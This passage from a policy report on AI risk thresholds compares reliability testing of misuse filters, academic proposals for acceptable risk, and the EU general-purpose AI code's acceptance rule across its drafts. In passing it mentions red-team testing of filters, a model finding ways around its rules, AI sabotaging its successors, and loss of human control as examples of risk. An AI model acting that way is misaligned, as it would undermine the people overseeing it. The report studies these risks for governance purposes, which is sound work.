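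The required reliability is at least low enough to test. A developer could hire teams of skilled testers, give each team several weeks, and count how many get past the filter. If the teams are independent and as capable as real attackers, and all of 149 teams fail, the developer can be 95% confident that the filter stops all but one in 50 such attackers. The same test would need 29 teams for the weakest limit of SIL 1 and about 3,000 for the weakest limit of SIL 3. A filter that misses one request in 1,000 would probably do badly, because a team can easily send thousands of requests.

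The result would not stay valid for long. Exida, a company that certifies safety equipment, suggests 30 million hours of operation across at least ten applications as sufficient experience with a device. At a billion hours of use a day, the hypothetical chatbot from the aviation example would accumulate those hours in about 43 minutes. But Lundteigen warns that a hardware or software upgrade can invalidate such experience. Attackers can also make it out of date by sharing a new technique. Plant operators retest their safety functions at regular intervals, record failures and recalculate reliability. A developer would have to retest a filter after every significant change to the filter or the model, and whenever a new method of attack became known.

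The standard's objections to AI would also apply to the filter, since it is usually a trained model itself. A conventional shutdown system is a better match. OpenAI can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, and its staff can test this repeatedly without predicting what a model will do. In a plant, however, the SIL covers the whole chain from the pressure sensor to the valve. The equivalent of the sensor is the person or monitoring system that must notice a model misbehaving before anyone orders a halt.

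## Academic proposals for AI risk thresholds

A developer that treats a misuse filter as a safety function has to start from an accident frequency it will tolerate, and no regulator has set one for frontier AI. Since 2024, several research groups have studied how older industries chose their limits. Most of the groups proposed a procedure for setting a limit and left the number to governments.

### How regulators chose their limits

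In June 2024 Koessler and colleagues looked for general guidance on defining a risk threshold but found none they considered good. They therefore reviewed limits in aviation, nuclear power, spaceflight, shipping, and the transport and storage of hazardous materials, without trying to be systematic. Regulators in these fields had used three methods. Some looked at the risks people already run, as Starr did. A few weighed costs against benefits. Most appeared to have reviewed the limits in other industries or countries and copied them.

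Copying may explain why so many regulators use the same figure for individual risk, a 1 in a million chance of death per year. If most regulators copied it, their agreement is weaker support for applying the figure to AI, because it is closer to one repeated judgment than to many independent ones. Koessler and colleagues do not trace who copied whom, so the finding is an impression from a partial review. Regulators also use the figure in different ways. In Britain, for instance, it is the lower of HSE's two boundaries, not the maximum.

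Limits for large accidents vary much more. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the frequency that regulators treat as acceptable ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year, so precedents for a societal limit on AI risk can differ by a factor of 100,000. Koessler and colleagues took this range from a 2020 survey by Ehrhart and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories. The loosest limit is British and covers the transport of dangerous substances, while the strictest is Swiss and covers fixed installations and tunnels. The British limit treats frequencies above 1 in 10,000 per year as unacceptable, compared with 1 in a billion for the Swiss limit.

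Shipping is the main industry in which regulators did a systematic cost-benefit analysis, and even they relied on figures from aviation. They calculated aviation's benefit for each death it causes, using company revenue to measure the benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. As a hypothetical example, if airlines earned $1 billion for each life lost, a shipping sector with revenue of $20 billion could tolerate 20 deaths a year. By the same ratio, an AI company with revenue of $100 billion could tolerate 100, and could increase that limit by raising its prices. Koessler and colleagues raise a different concern, that much of AI's benefit, such as basic scientific advances, may never appear in anyone's revenue.

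The researchers think cost-benefit analysis may be necessary for AI because perhaps no other industry offers comparable benefits. They therefore adopted none of the numbers from the five industries they reviewed, but drew from them a list of choices that regulators have to make. One is how many scenarios a single limit should cover. American officials, for example, replaced three rocket-launch limits of 30 in a million each, for debris, toxic gas and blast, with one limit of 100 in a million. The total hardly changed, but a launch with a risk of 80 in a million from debris and almost none from the other two hazards would have failed under the old rule and passes under the new one. A single limit for all misuse of an AI model would likewise let a developer offset a serious biological risk against a low risk of cyberattacks.

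A risk threshold also depends on the period and area it covers. Koessler and colleagues suggest that an annual limit might suit companies' planning, but a group could take several years to build a biological weapon. The 1983 US nuclear safety goals covered cancer deaths within 50 miles of a plant, whereas an AI company would probably have to count harm anywhere in the world.

### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

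Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds, and they cite the NRC's safety goals as a precedent. Under their approach, a company sets a limit on risk, models how its system could lead to harm, and then finds the capability level at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit.

The numbers in this example are invented. A company decides that its AI model must not raise the yearly chance of a week-long power cut in a major city by more than 2 in 1,000. It assumes that 20 groups a year will try to cause one. To succeed, a group must break into a grid operator's network, reach the control system, and keep the power off for a week. Experts estimate the chance of success at each stage for groups helped by models with different scores on a simulated intrusion.

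| Model's test score | Break into network | Reach controls | Keep power off | Yearly chance with 20 groups | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 10% | 5% | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | none |
| 25% | 12% | 5% | 1% | 1.2 in 1,000 | 0.2 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 20% | 5% | 1% | 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 75% | 25% | 20% | 1% | 10 in 1,000 | 9 in 1,000 |

The increase passes the limit at a score between 50% and 75%. The company might set its capability threshold at 50%, which leaves some room for error, and require extra safeguards for any model that scores higher.

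A company that asked only whether its model could help an attacker would have stopped at 25%. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues thought that most companies asked only this, and that ignoring likelihood could make capability thresholds too strict. A risk threshold can therefore loosen a company's rules as well as tighten them.

The result depends heavily on the number of groups. With 40 groups, the increase at a score of 50% is 2 in 1,000, which leaves no room for error. With four, the increase stays within the limit even at a score of 75%. The company doesn't know the attackers, and the agencies that watch them know little about the model. The company also has a reason to assume that there are few attackers. Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors estimate separate stages, which makes it harder for anyone to steer the final answer. They would also let a company with good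 reason to distrust the estimates keep a capability threshold that fails the calculation. This is sensible while the estimates are poor, but it restores some of the discretion that the limit was supposed to remove.

### Indicators for danger and for safeguards

Eight months later, Campos and colleagues turned a similar idea into a procedure a company could run day to day. The company states a risk tolerance, preferably as a probability and a severity per unit of time. It then translates the tolerance into two measurable thresholds, one for a "key risk indicator" of danger, such as a test score, and one for a "key control indicator" of how well the safeguards work.

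In the power-grid example, a score of 75% adds 9 in 1,000 to the yearly risk, and the tolerance is 2 in 1,000. If safeguards work by denying some groups the model entirely, they have to stop seven groups in nine, or 78%. With a tolerance of 1 in 1,000, they would have to stop eight in nine. Any two of the tolerance, the test score and the strength of the safeguards determine the third. If the company can't reach the required strength, Campos and colleagues say it must pause development.

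The paper gives an example, which it calls fictional, based on a set of hacking exercises called Cybench. A model that solves 60% of them triggers a specified level of security, so that the risk of economic damage on the scale of $500 million stays below 1% per year. The paper acknowledges that current methods can hardly establish such a link between test scores and risk. It proposes asking panels of experts which tasks a model would have to complete before, say, a criminal group became ten percentage points more likely to get malware into a large company.

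Much of the procedure comes from older industries. The scenarios follow the fault trees and event trees used in nuclear power and aviation. The rules on who decides draw more on banks and listed companies, with a named owner for each risk, a board committee to oversee management, and internal auditors who report to the board.

Campos and colleagues also require a company to justify any significant departure from the tolerances of other industries, for instance with a detailed cost-benefit analysis. This gives precedent more weight than any of the other proposals do, because the older limit becomes the default. The British and Swiss limits for 1,000 deaths differ, however, so they can't both be the default. To show the format, Campos and colleagues give a sample tolerance of a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If such damage killed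 50 people, this tolerance would be 500 times HSE's limit, and a company that adopted it would have to justify the difference.

Wisakanto and colleagues, who also adapted probabilistic risk assessment in 2025, avoid precise probabilities. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, assessors using their method place each scenario in one of six severity bands, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and in a likelihood band. A matrix then converts the pair into a risk level. Assessors estimate likelihood by multiplying the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance that harm follows. Broad bands suit guesses better than decimals do, but they can hide a tenfold difference between two models in the same band, which may matter to a regulator.

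### Safety margins without a limit

Raman and colleagues at Berkeley reviewed methods in aviation, healthcare, nuclear energy and chemical manufacturing, and concluded that no single approach fits all four industries. One of their examples is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which considers how likely a medical device is to malfunction, how likely a malfunction is to hurt the patient, and how many patients are exposed. If a device fails in 1 in 1,000 patients, a tenth of failures cause injury and 100,000 people use it, the FDA can expect ten injuries. An AI developer can count its users but seldom knows how likely its system is to fail or how likely a failure is to hurt someone.

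Raman and colleagues adopted these methods but not the tolerances. Their sample thresholds use placeholders for numbers, such as an "x%" rise in the reach of misinformation or a "y%" acceleration of AI research, which governments and others are to fill in after wide consultation. Their threshold for biological and similar weapons applies when a model is substantially more useful to an attacker than the internet and the scientific literature, and it includes no placeholder or probability.

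They ask for a margin of safety instead of a number. They say developers should act when the increase in risk is "substantial", before it becomes "severe". For a model whose weights the developer plans to publish, they suggest a threshold about halfway to human expert ability, because users can easily retrain such a model and nobody can recall it. They also want some thresholds to apply regardless of a model's built-in safeguards, which they considered easy to defeat in early 2025.

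When a trial's average result is below the threshold but its confidence interval extends above it, Raman and colleagues see a reason to run a larger trial before anyone concludes that the model is safe. Suppose the threshold is a 10-percentage-point increase in how often volunteers complete a dangerous task when they have a model's help. If a trial finds an average increase of 6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 12, the average is below the threshold but the upper end of the interval is above it.

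A safety margin is hard to assess without a known limit. An engineer who designs a beam for twice its expected load knows the size of the margin, but a threshold set "halfway to expert" may leave an enormous margin or none, depending on how much harm a half-expert can do. Raman and colleagues defend "good, not perfect" thresholds, arguing that evidence is scarce and waiting is dangerous. That argument is reasonable for a first draft, but it fits less well with their view that intolerable risks are absolute and that no benefit can justify them. A rule that strict needs a clear boundary, and they say explicitly that they do not draw one.

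### Who sets the limit

*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, which Behrens and Özcan wrote for the think tank Centre for Future Generations in late 2024, focuses more on who chooses a limit than on how to calculate it. It compares nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. Behrens and Özcan picked industries that can harm the public, in some cases across borders, and that already had well-developed ways to control the danger.

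In all four, a public authority decides what level of risk is acceptable, companies have to prove that they meet it, and inspectors keep checking after a product is on sale. The limits take many forms. Food regulators cap the pesticide residue in a crop. Danish medicines regulators weigh a drug's benefits against its side effects instead of setting an absolute limit, and they can revise their decision as patients send in reports. Behrens and Özcan found that AI companies had inverted this arrangement, because each company chose its own acceptable risk and decided how to measure it. In their example, under the policies of the time, Anthropic would have stopped developing a model that could help a science student create a pathogen, while OpenAI would have withheld it from the public but could have continued developing it.

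They mistake two NRC figures for requirements on operators: a core-damage benchmark and a proposed limit on large releases that the NRC abandoned. Their argument still holds, because it concerns the division of labour between regulators and companies and doesn't depend on the specific figures.

The choice of industries is a bigger weakness. All four had mature regulation, so the comparison can't show whether the same arrangement works for an industry as young as AI. Behrens and Özcan note that several industries acquired their rules only after a disaster. The United States, for example, adopted safety procedures for federal dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam collapsed. The comparison with medicines is also limited because the patient who takes a drug's risk usually gets its benefit too, while someone who dies in an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model.

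Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set thresholds, and Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which between 51% and 78% of experts wanted third parties to set them. Levy and Perl observed in April 2026 that no major jurisdiction had decided on an acceptable failure rate for AI. They want the public to debate a rate for each kind of high-risk system, and standards bodies to then turn the result into technical requirements. They warn that in fields such as emergency response and urgent medical triage, regulators would have no accident record or existing consensus to work from.

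### Requirements that do not depend on a probability

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Chloé Touzet and colleagues describe how the US Navy's submarine programme certifies that a hull will stay watertight and that the boat can recover from flooding. The Navy accepts only evidence that someone else can check, such as measurements, test results and records of where each part came from. It does not certify submarines by comparing an estimated probability with a limit, because nobody can verify a probability in this way.

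Touzet and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, compared submarines with nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity and finance. All five combine probabilities with deterministic requirements, which specify an event that the system must survive, however unlikely. An airliner must be able to climb even if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off. Banks estimate the odds of large losses but must also pass stress tests in which regulators assume a severe recession.

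Banks often use "value at risk", the loss they expect to exceed only on, say, one day in twenty. This figure doesn't show whether the loss on that day would be slightly larger or ruinous, so many banks also calculate the average loss on the worst days. An AI risk tolerance like the one Campos and colleagues use as an illustration, a 1% yearly chance of damage on the scale of $500 million, has the same limitation, because it treats a model that might cause $600 million of damage the same as one that might cause $600 billion.

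Touzet and colleagues conclude from the five industries that AI also needs both kinds of requirement. They go further for the gravest dangers, arguing that the probability "must be zero", and they would require proof of this. Their precedents don't meet that standard. The Navy describes its goal as "maximum reasonable assurance". An airliner must be able to survive the loss of one engine, but the rule doesn't specify what happens if it loses all of them.

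Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can supply such a proof of safety for current AI. Its uses are open-ended, its inner workings are opaque, and a model may find ways around the rules it is given. They therefore call for urgent research into AI that developers can prove safe. If a regulator imposed their requirement before that research succeeded, no frontier model could meet it. A stress test would be easier to adopt. A regulator could tell a company to assume that thieves have copied a model's weights, or that its main filter has failed, and ask what would still prevent a disaster.

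### Engineering codes as an upper bound

In online debates about AI, some people skip the procedures and take numbers directly from engineering codes. American bridge designers aim for a "reliability index" of 3.5, which corresponds to a chance of about 1 in 4,300 that a bridge fails during its 75-year life, or about 1 in 320,000 per year. They argue that a society that demands this much reliability from a structure whose collapse might kill dozens of people can't reasonably accept a higher chance of human extinction.

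The Citicorp tower in New York provides a much looser bound. In 1978 its engineer calculated that, in the worst case, a storm of a strength expected once every 16 years could bring it down, and welders secretly reinforced it. The repair shows that an annual collapse risk of 1 in 16 was too high, but not what level would have been acceptable.

The argument is fairly strong as an upper bound, because it needs only the premise that a worse outcome should not get a more lenient limit. A defender of AI development can reply that AI's benefits are also larger than a bridge's. The bridge figure understates how often real bridges fail, because it comes from a calculation about loads and materials that leaves out serious blunders in design and construction. A bound taken from one bridge may still be far too loose for a risk to everyone alive.

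### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Precedents | What it borrows | Resulting rule for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koessler and colleagues | Aviation, nuclear, space, shipping, hazardous materials | Structure, including the NRC's use of goals to judge other rules | Use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds |
| Campos and colleagues | Nuclear, aviation, finance and corporate governance | Methods, with older tolerances as the default | Match safeguards to measured danger, or stop development |
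| Raman and colleagues | Medical devices, aviation, nuclear, chemicals | Methods of estimating risk | Set cautious thresholds with a margin; governments supply the numbers |
| Behrens and Özcan | Nuclear, food, medicines, aviation | Division of labour between regulator and company | Government sets the limit, and developers prove they meet it |
| Touzet and colleagues | Nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, finance, submarines | The mix of probabilities and fixed requirements | Compare most risks with a limit; require proof for the gravest |
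| Online argument from engineering codes | Bridges and buildings | Numbers | Keep the chance of extinction below what the codes allow |

The academic proposals all name their precedents explicitly, and all cite aviation and nuclear power. This agreement deserves some of the same suspicion as the agreement among regulators, because it partly reflects researchers building on one another's work. Campos and four of his co-authors also worked on the paper by Touzet and colleagues, which reproduces their earlier framework as a possible model. Raman and colleagues cite both Koessler and Campos.

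### Estimates to compare with a limit

A limit is useful only if someone can produce an estimate to compare with it. In September 2026 Jackson and colleagues noted that most analysis of catastrophic AI risk was still qualitative, which makes it hard to use for setting thresholds. A few papers from the second half of 2026 do include numbers.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) work from risk to capability for cyberattacks. For each type of attack, they calculate the expected yearly harm by multiplying the number of attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm from a success. They do this with and without AI, and take the difference as the harm that AI adds. They then multiply this added harm by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for a model that the public can use through the company's servers,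 lower for one restricted to trusted customers, and possibly higher for one with published weights.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would add $400 million of harm a year on the company's servers, and the limit is $1 billion. A factor of 0.3 for trusted customers brings the harm to $120 million, which is under the limit, while a factor of 3 for published weights brings it to $1.2 billion, which is over. A threshold based on capability alone would give both releases the same result.

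Anterola and colleagues measure existing harm using an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion. A model that raised cybercrime by 1% would add $5 billion a year based on the global estimate, or $166 million based on the FBI figure. Their benchmark is the definition of catastrophic risk in recent California and New York laws, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The added harm would exceed $1 billion only under the global estimate. They warn that the comparison is loose, because California's law counts damage from a single incident and the estimate covers a whole year.

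Most of their other inputs are values they chose for illustration. They found too little evidence to support any number for biological weapons. For AI that automates AI research, they gave up on estimating harm and proposed a threshold based on whether a model breaks the previous trend in the rate of AI progress. Their expected-harm method therefore produced an estimate in only one of the three areas they studied.

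*CENTRY* (2026) also defines risk as expected harm. It proposes a "risk budget" that gives each component of an AI system its own limit, which resembles how British aviation regulators divided a total risk among failure conditions. It also proposes a statistical method for updating each component's estimated risk as the system operates. This would suit AI systems, which change much faster than aircraft.

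*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the loss of human control over AI as a hazard rate, the chance per month that control is lost if it hasn't been lost already. Monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e⁻ᴴ. A hazard of 0.01 per month gives H = 0.12 after a year, or a probability of about 11%.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) takes its main scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, a period of very rapid AI progress lasts 18 months and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe. If outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, the probability falls to about 40%. These figures are judgments made for a worked example, and the paper also reports results using 25% instead of 75%.

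Even so, they can be compared with the highest chance of a major disaster that HSE thought society might tolerate, 1 in 1,000 per year, or about 0.00008 per month. The full-speed scenario's 75% probability corresponds to H = 1.39, or 0.077 per month if the hazard is constant, which is roughly 900 times HSE's limit. If the 40% were spread over as long as ten years, the hazard would still be about 50 times that limit, which concerned far smaller disasters. For someone who accepts these probabilities, adopting a limit from an older industry would effectively ban development at anything like the scenario's speed. Someone who thinks the danger is thousands of times lower could adopt the same limit and continue development.

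The hazard model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* also complicates the choice of unit, because some of the danger builds up with each month that AI spends at a given level of capability, and some with each increase in capability. A yearly limit suits the first kind of danger. If a company's knowledge of safety does not improve in the meantime, the second kind is the same whether the company makes a given advance in one month or in twelve. The company could then meet a yearly limit by spreading the advance over more years, without reducing the total danger.

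## Risk acceptance criteria in the EU code for general-purpose AI

Most academic proposals for AI risk thresholds leave governments to set the number. The European Union could have set one in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, but the drafters left that to AI companies. A company that signs the code agrees to proceed with a model only if the risks are acceptable under criteria the company writes itself. The drafters published three drafts before the final text and explained many of their changes, so the history of this rule is easier to follow than that of the Seoul commitments.

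### The duty in the AI Act

The code is a guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". Systemic risks are large-scale risks specific to these models, such as help with biological weapons or the loss of human control over AI. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 56 provides for the code and requires its measures to be proportionate to the risks.

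Neither article specifies how much risk may remain after mitigation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says it is unclear what "assess and mitigate" means in practice and describes the code as an attempt to fill in the details.

Article 9 of the Act does contain a test of acceptability for other products. The developer of a "high-risk" AI system, such as software that screens job applicants, must reduce both the remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk to an acceptable level. Article 9 doesn't set a numerical limit either.

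The European Commission appointed independent experts to draft the code. Matthias Samwald chaired the working group on risk assessment, Yoshua Bengio the group on technical safeguards and Marietje Schaake the group on governance. Companies sign voluntarily, and following the code is not conclusive proof that they comply with the AI Act.

### What "acceptable" means in international standards

The language of acceptance criteria comes from general risk management and product safety, where the main international standards differ on whose judgment determines whether a risk is acceptable. Under ISO 31000, an organisation sets its own "risk criteria" for judging how much a risk matters to its objectives, whereas ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines tolerable risk by the current values of society. A company's ISO 31000 criteria could therefore allow a risk that society would not tolerate.

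ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices, lets the manufacturer set the acceptable level of risk but requires it to follow a prescribed process. The manufacturer must write criteria for acceptable risk, including for harms whose probability nobody can estimate, and then judge each remaining risk and the overall risk. When a risk is too high and further reduction isn't practicable, the manufacturer may still accept it if the medical benefits outweigh it.

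The final EU code resembles ISO 14971 except in the weighing of benefits. This may come from Article 9 of the AI Act, which also pairs individual risk with overall risk, but the drafters cited neither the article nor the standard as the basis for their acceptance rule. Enforcement also differs. In Europe, an independent body must approve a high-risk device such as a heart valve before its maker can sell it, but an AI developer does not need such approval under the code.

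### From "intolerable" to "acceptable"

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), which the chairs published in November, described "if-then" requirements, under which a model with a certain capability would need certain safeguards. Each developer would sort dangerous capabilities and other sources of risk into tiers of severity, including at least one at which the risk would be "intolerable absent appropriate safeguards". The developer would keep risks below that level and describe "how risk will be minimised beyond that".

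Setting an upper limit on risk and continuing to reduce risk below it resembles the British tolerability doctrine. However, the chairs listed the Seoul commitments among their sources, and the word "intolerable" more likely comes from them than from British safety regulation. The chairs also asked readers what the tiers should be and whether a standard was already emerging, so they had not settled on an existing scheme.

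The November draft was more lenient than the British doctrine in one respect. A developer that had reached its own conditions for stopping could continue if it improved its safeguards or presented a cost-benefit analysis. In Britain, an operator can't ordinarily use the benefits of an activity to justify a risk above the upper limit. Under the draft, an AI company with a very profitable model could have used a cost-benefit analysis to exceed its own limit.

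A month later, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* replaced "intolerable" with "unacceptable" without explanation and removed the cost-benefit route. Developers now had to set an unacceptable tier for each risk, justify where they set it, and explain why their safeguards would reduce the risk to an acceptable level, "accounting for a margin of safety".

Two provisions of the December draft could have led to a common limit. One required developers to define their tiers, where possible, on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". The other required them to follow any guidance from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, including on what level of risk was unacceptable. If the AI Office had issued a figure, signatories would have had to adopt it.

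The chairs removed the common scale in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025), explaining that it contradicted the freedom they had given companies to define tiers in different ways. Companies had the most freedom in this draft, which let them base tiers on capabilities, harmful outcomes, expected harm or "quantitative estimates of risk". A company could therefore have used a nuclear-style limit, such as a maximum yearly probability of a mass-casualty attack, as its only criterion for that risk.

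The chairs gave two examples of unacceptable risk tiers, neither of which includes a probability, and said the examples were only meant to illustrate the structure. In one, a model can fully automate cyberattacks as large as those of a well-resourced state, at no more than the cost of human experts. In the other, a model sabotages the development of its successors.

The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025), published in July 2025, requires tiers based on capabilities, to which a company may add risk estimates. For risks outside a specified list, a company may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The final text drops the earlier requirement for an unacceptable tier. A company now needs at least one tier "that has not been reached by the model" and must explain how it uses its tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

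| | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required boundary | A tier of intolerable risk without safeguards | An unacceptable tier for each risk | An unacceptable tier for selected risks | A tier the model has not reached |
| Basis for tiers | Severity of capabilities and other sources of risk | Capabilities, scenarios, expected harm or use | Any of several measures, including risk estimates alone | Capabilities, with risk estimates optional |
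| Common scale | Open question | Where possible | Removed | None |
| Duty once below the limit | Minimise risk further | Mitigate risk appropriately | Consider whether more mitigation is warranted | None in the acceptance rule |

The final July text sets a firmer condition for proceeding than the March draft. The draft committed developers to using the comparison with their criteria "to inform the decision" on whether to proceed, though it also required them to reduce an unacceptable risk before going ahead. Under the July text, developers "will only proceed" if they have determined that the risks are acceptable. If a risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, they must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model, and then repeat the assessment.

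The July acceptance rule no longer requires developers to consider reducing a risk they already find acceptable. All three drafts had included some form of this requirement, which was the part closest to ALARP. Under the July rule, as under the Seoul commitments, a developer does not have to add even a cheap safeguard once the risk is acceptable. The developer might still have to do so under the more general commitment to keep its practices up to the state of the art.

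### How the final rule works

A company identifies the risks from its model and writes scenarios in which they could cause harm. It then gathers evidence, including tests of the model, and estimates the probability and severity of each harm, either as a number or as a description such as "moderate". Finally, it applies its criteria, with a safety margin, to decide whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable.

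The safety margin must allow for errors in testing, improvements to the model after testing, and the failure of safeguards. Suppose a company sets a tier for cyberattacks at the point where a model succeeds in 60% of simulated intrusions, and its new model succeeds in 40%. Its earlier models were up to 10 percentage points better than its tests had indicated, and tools released later could add another 15 points. The company should plan for 65% (40 + 10 + 15) and treat the model as having reached the tier.

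The same model would have passed if the tier had been set at 70%. The code lets the company choose where to set the tier, but requires it to justify the choice. A safety margin protects against errors in measuring the model, but not against a badly placed tier. Safety margins for bridges and aircraft have a similar limitation, but someone other than the manufacturer usually sets the load or failure rate that the design must meet.

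The requirement to judge the overall risk is hard to apply to capability tiers. If a company had five independent risks, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year, the chance of at least one disaster in a year would be about 1 in 200, which the company could compare with a limit. No similar calculation combines a middle tier for biology with a high tier for cyberattacks. A company that uses only capability tiers therefore has to either rely on general judgment for the overall risk or make the risk estimates that using tiers was meant to avoid.

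The code requires companies to estimate the probability and severity of each risk, as safety engineers do, but it doesn't require them to state their acceptance criteria in those terms. A company could estimate a 1% yearly chance of a serious attack and still judge the risk acceptable because the model had not reached a capability tier. In its model report to the AI Office, which resembles a safety case, the company would have to justify this judgment in detail and describe foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail.

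### Precedents named in the texts

The drafters did name standards and doctrines from outside AI, mainly for purposes other than deciding how much risk to accept.

| Precedent | Version | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | November, December and March | General source; disclosure of outside input into decisions |
| ISO/IEC 27001 and US government (NIST) security standards | December | Cybersecurity |
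| RAND's security levels | December and March | Protection against the theft of a model |
| Three Lines model from the Institute of Internal Auditors | December | Division of responsibility within a company |
| Precautionary principle | December, March and July | Identification of risks when data are poor |

In all four versions of the code, the rules on accepting risk set no maximum probability of harm and do not mention nuclear power, aviation, railways, chemical plants or medical devices as models to follow. The drafters used placeholders to show what a numerical estimate might look like. In March they gave the example of a model with "an X% likelihood of causing €Y in losses", and in July a matrix of "X-Y%" against "X-Y EUR damage".

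The drafters cited the treaty article that contains the precautionary principle, an established part of EU environmental policy. They used the principle to make developers consider how models are likely to improve and spread, even when evidence of a danger is incomplete. The principle can be a reason to add a risk to a company's list, but it does not determine how much of that risk the company may accept.

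RAND, an American research organisation, defines five levels of security for AI companies, based on the attackers each level can stop. These levels are the closest equivalent in the drafts to the numbered grades used in biosafety and process safety. In December and March, the chairs used the third level as the baseline for protecting a model's weights. In July, Samwald and colleagues instead had each company define a security goal that covers, among other threats, an attack by about ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million. They set a figure for the attacker's budget, but not for the chance of a successful attack or the harm it would cause.

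The code's use of ISO 31000 is less obvious because the chairs did not name the standard in their rules on risk assessment. They wrote in the December draft that they mainly aimed to align those rules closely with "existing standards in risk management". The draft describes risk assessment as identification, analysis and evaluation, to be carried out "systematically, iteratively, and collaboratively" with the best available information, "supplemented by further enquiry as necessary". ISO 31000 has the same three steps and almost identical wording. The final glossary's definition of systemic risk management is also very close to ISO 31000's definition of risk management.

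Such a long overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence. The drafters may have taken the wording from another document that had copied the standard, but the overlap is still stronger evidence of borrowing than the shared word "intolerable" is of a link between Seoul and British regulation. They borrowed a procedure that any organisation can use for any kind of risk, since ISO 31000 contains no limit on deaths or accidents that they could have copied.

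The final text takes its definition of risk from the AI Act, which follows Guide 51 in defining it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The code therefore uses a procedure from general management and a definition of risk from product safety. It does not adopt Guide 51's view that society's values determine what level of risk is tolerable.

### Two vice-chairs who knew the older rules

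Markus Anderljung and Marta Ziosi, two of the vice-chairs, have also written about risk management in other industries. Anderljung co-authored the 2024 GovAI paper on risk thresholds, which appeared five months before the code's first draft. Ziosi was lead author of the 2026 study of open problems in AI risk management, which came out after the code was final.

Anderljung, at least, knew about numerical limits in nuclear power and aviation when the drafting began, but this does not show that they influenced the text. He was vice-chair of the governance group rather than the risk-assessment group, and all the chairs and vice-chairs presented the drafts together. The GovAI paper also recommended using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, which would not necessarily call for a nuclear-style limit in the code. The final rule is compatible with this advice but doesn't require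 a company to derive its capability tiers from a limit on risk.

### Arguments during the consultation

The chairs received 427 submissions before the first draft, 354 on the November draft and 336 on the December draft. In explaining the acceptance rule, they do not mention anyone arguing for or against limits from another industry, but they do mention objections that bear on whether such limits could work.

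Some respondents argued that outcomes such as widespread economic damage are harder to predict than capabilities. The chairs accepted this in March and limited developers' forecasts to when their models would acquire dangerous capabilities. The objection applies equally to a numerical limit, because a developer that can't predict damage can't show that it is below a limit on damage. But the chairs still required developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm. If those estimates are good enough to inform a release decision, they can also be compared with a provisional limit, provided the developer states how uncertain they are.

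Respondents also said that tiers did not suit every risk, and the chairs made tiers compulsory only for selected risks. This exception is reasonable because a developer can test whether a model finds flaws in software, but the harm from large-scale discrimination depends more on where customers use the model than on how capable it is.

Companies were most concerned about anything that looked like a licence. In November, the chairs had asked for safety reports before the decisions those reports supported. Companies feared that this implied a need for approval before release, so in December the chairs made the report due by the day a model went on the market. The chairs thus chose not to adopt a central feature of aviation and nuclear regulation, where a manufacturer or operator needs official approval before it can start. Under the final code, a company must complete the report before release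 but does not have to wait for the AI Office to agree.

In March the chairs also removed performance indicators as "vulnerable to specification gaming". In December they had proposed, for example, that at least 80% of the tests used for the highest risk tier should be state of the art. A company with seven state-of-the-art tests out of ten would have failed, but it could have passed by dropping two of the weaker tests, which would have raised its share from 70% to 87.5% without adding any evidence.

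This was a good reason to drop those indicators, but it has little bearing on industrial tolerances, because the indicators measured how much assessment work a company had done rather than how likely an accident was. An operator can also manipulate a core damage frequency, but nuclear regulation usually addresses this by having someone else check the calculation.

The chairs reported that some respondents wanted stricter requirements for external assessment, while others wanted it to be entirely voluntary. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI wants later rules to work towards explicit limits. The code leaves room for this because its drafters expected it to be an interim measure until Europe adopts formal standards for general-purpose AI models.

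An acceptance rule is harder to apply to developers who publish their models' weights, because they can't recall the copies. The March draft reflected this by requiring a plan to stop making a model available, but only "if not openly released". The final text lists withdrawal and recall among the possible responses to unacceptable risk, but the developer of an open model has to decide whether the risk is acceptable before releasing it. The safety margin should therefore be wider for open models.

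The final text also exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This resembles a marginal risk argument, since a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. The exemption covers more models as open models improve, even if the absolute danger from all of them is rising.

### Models similar to one already judged safe

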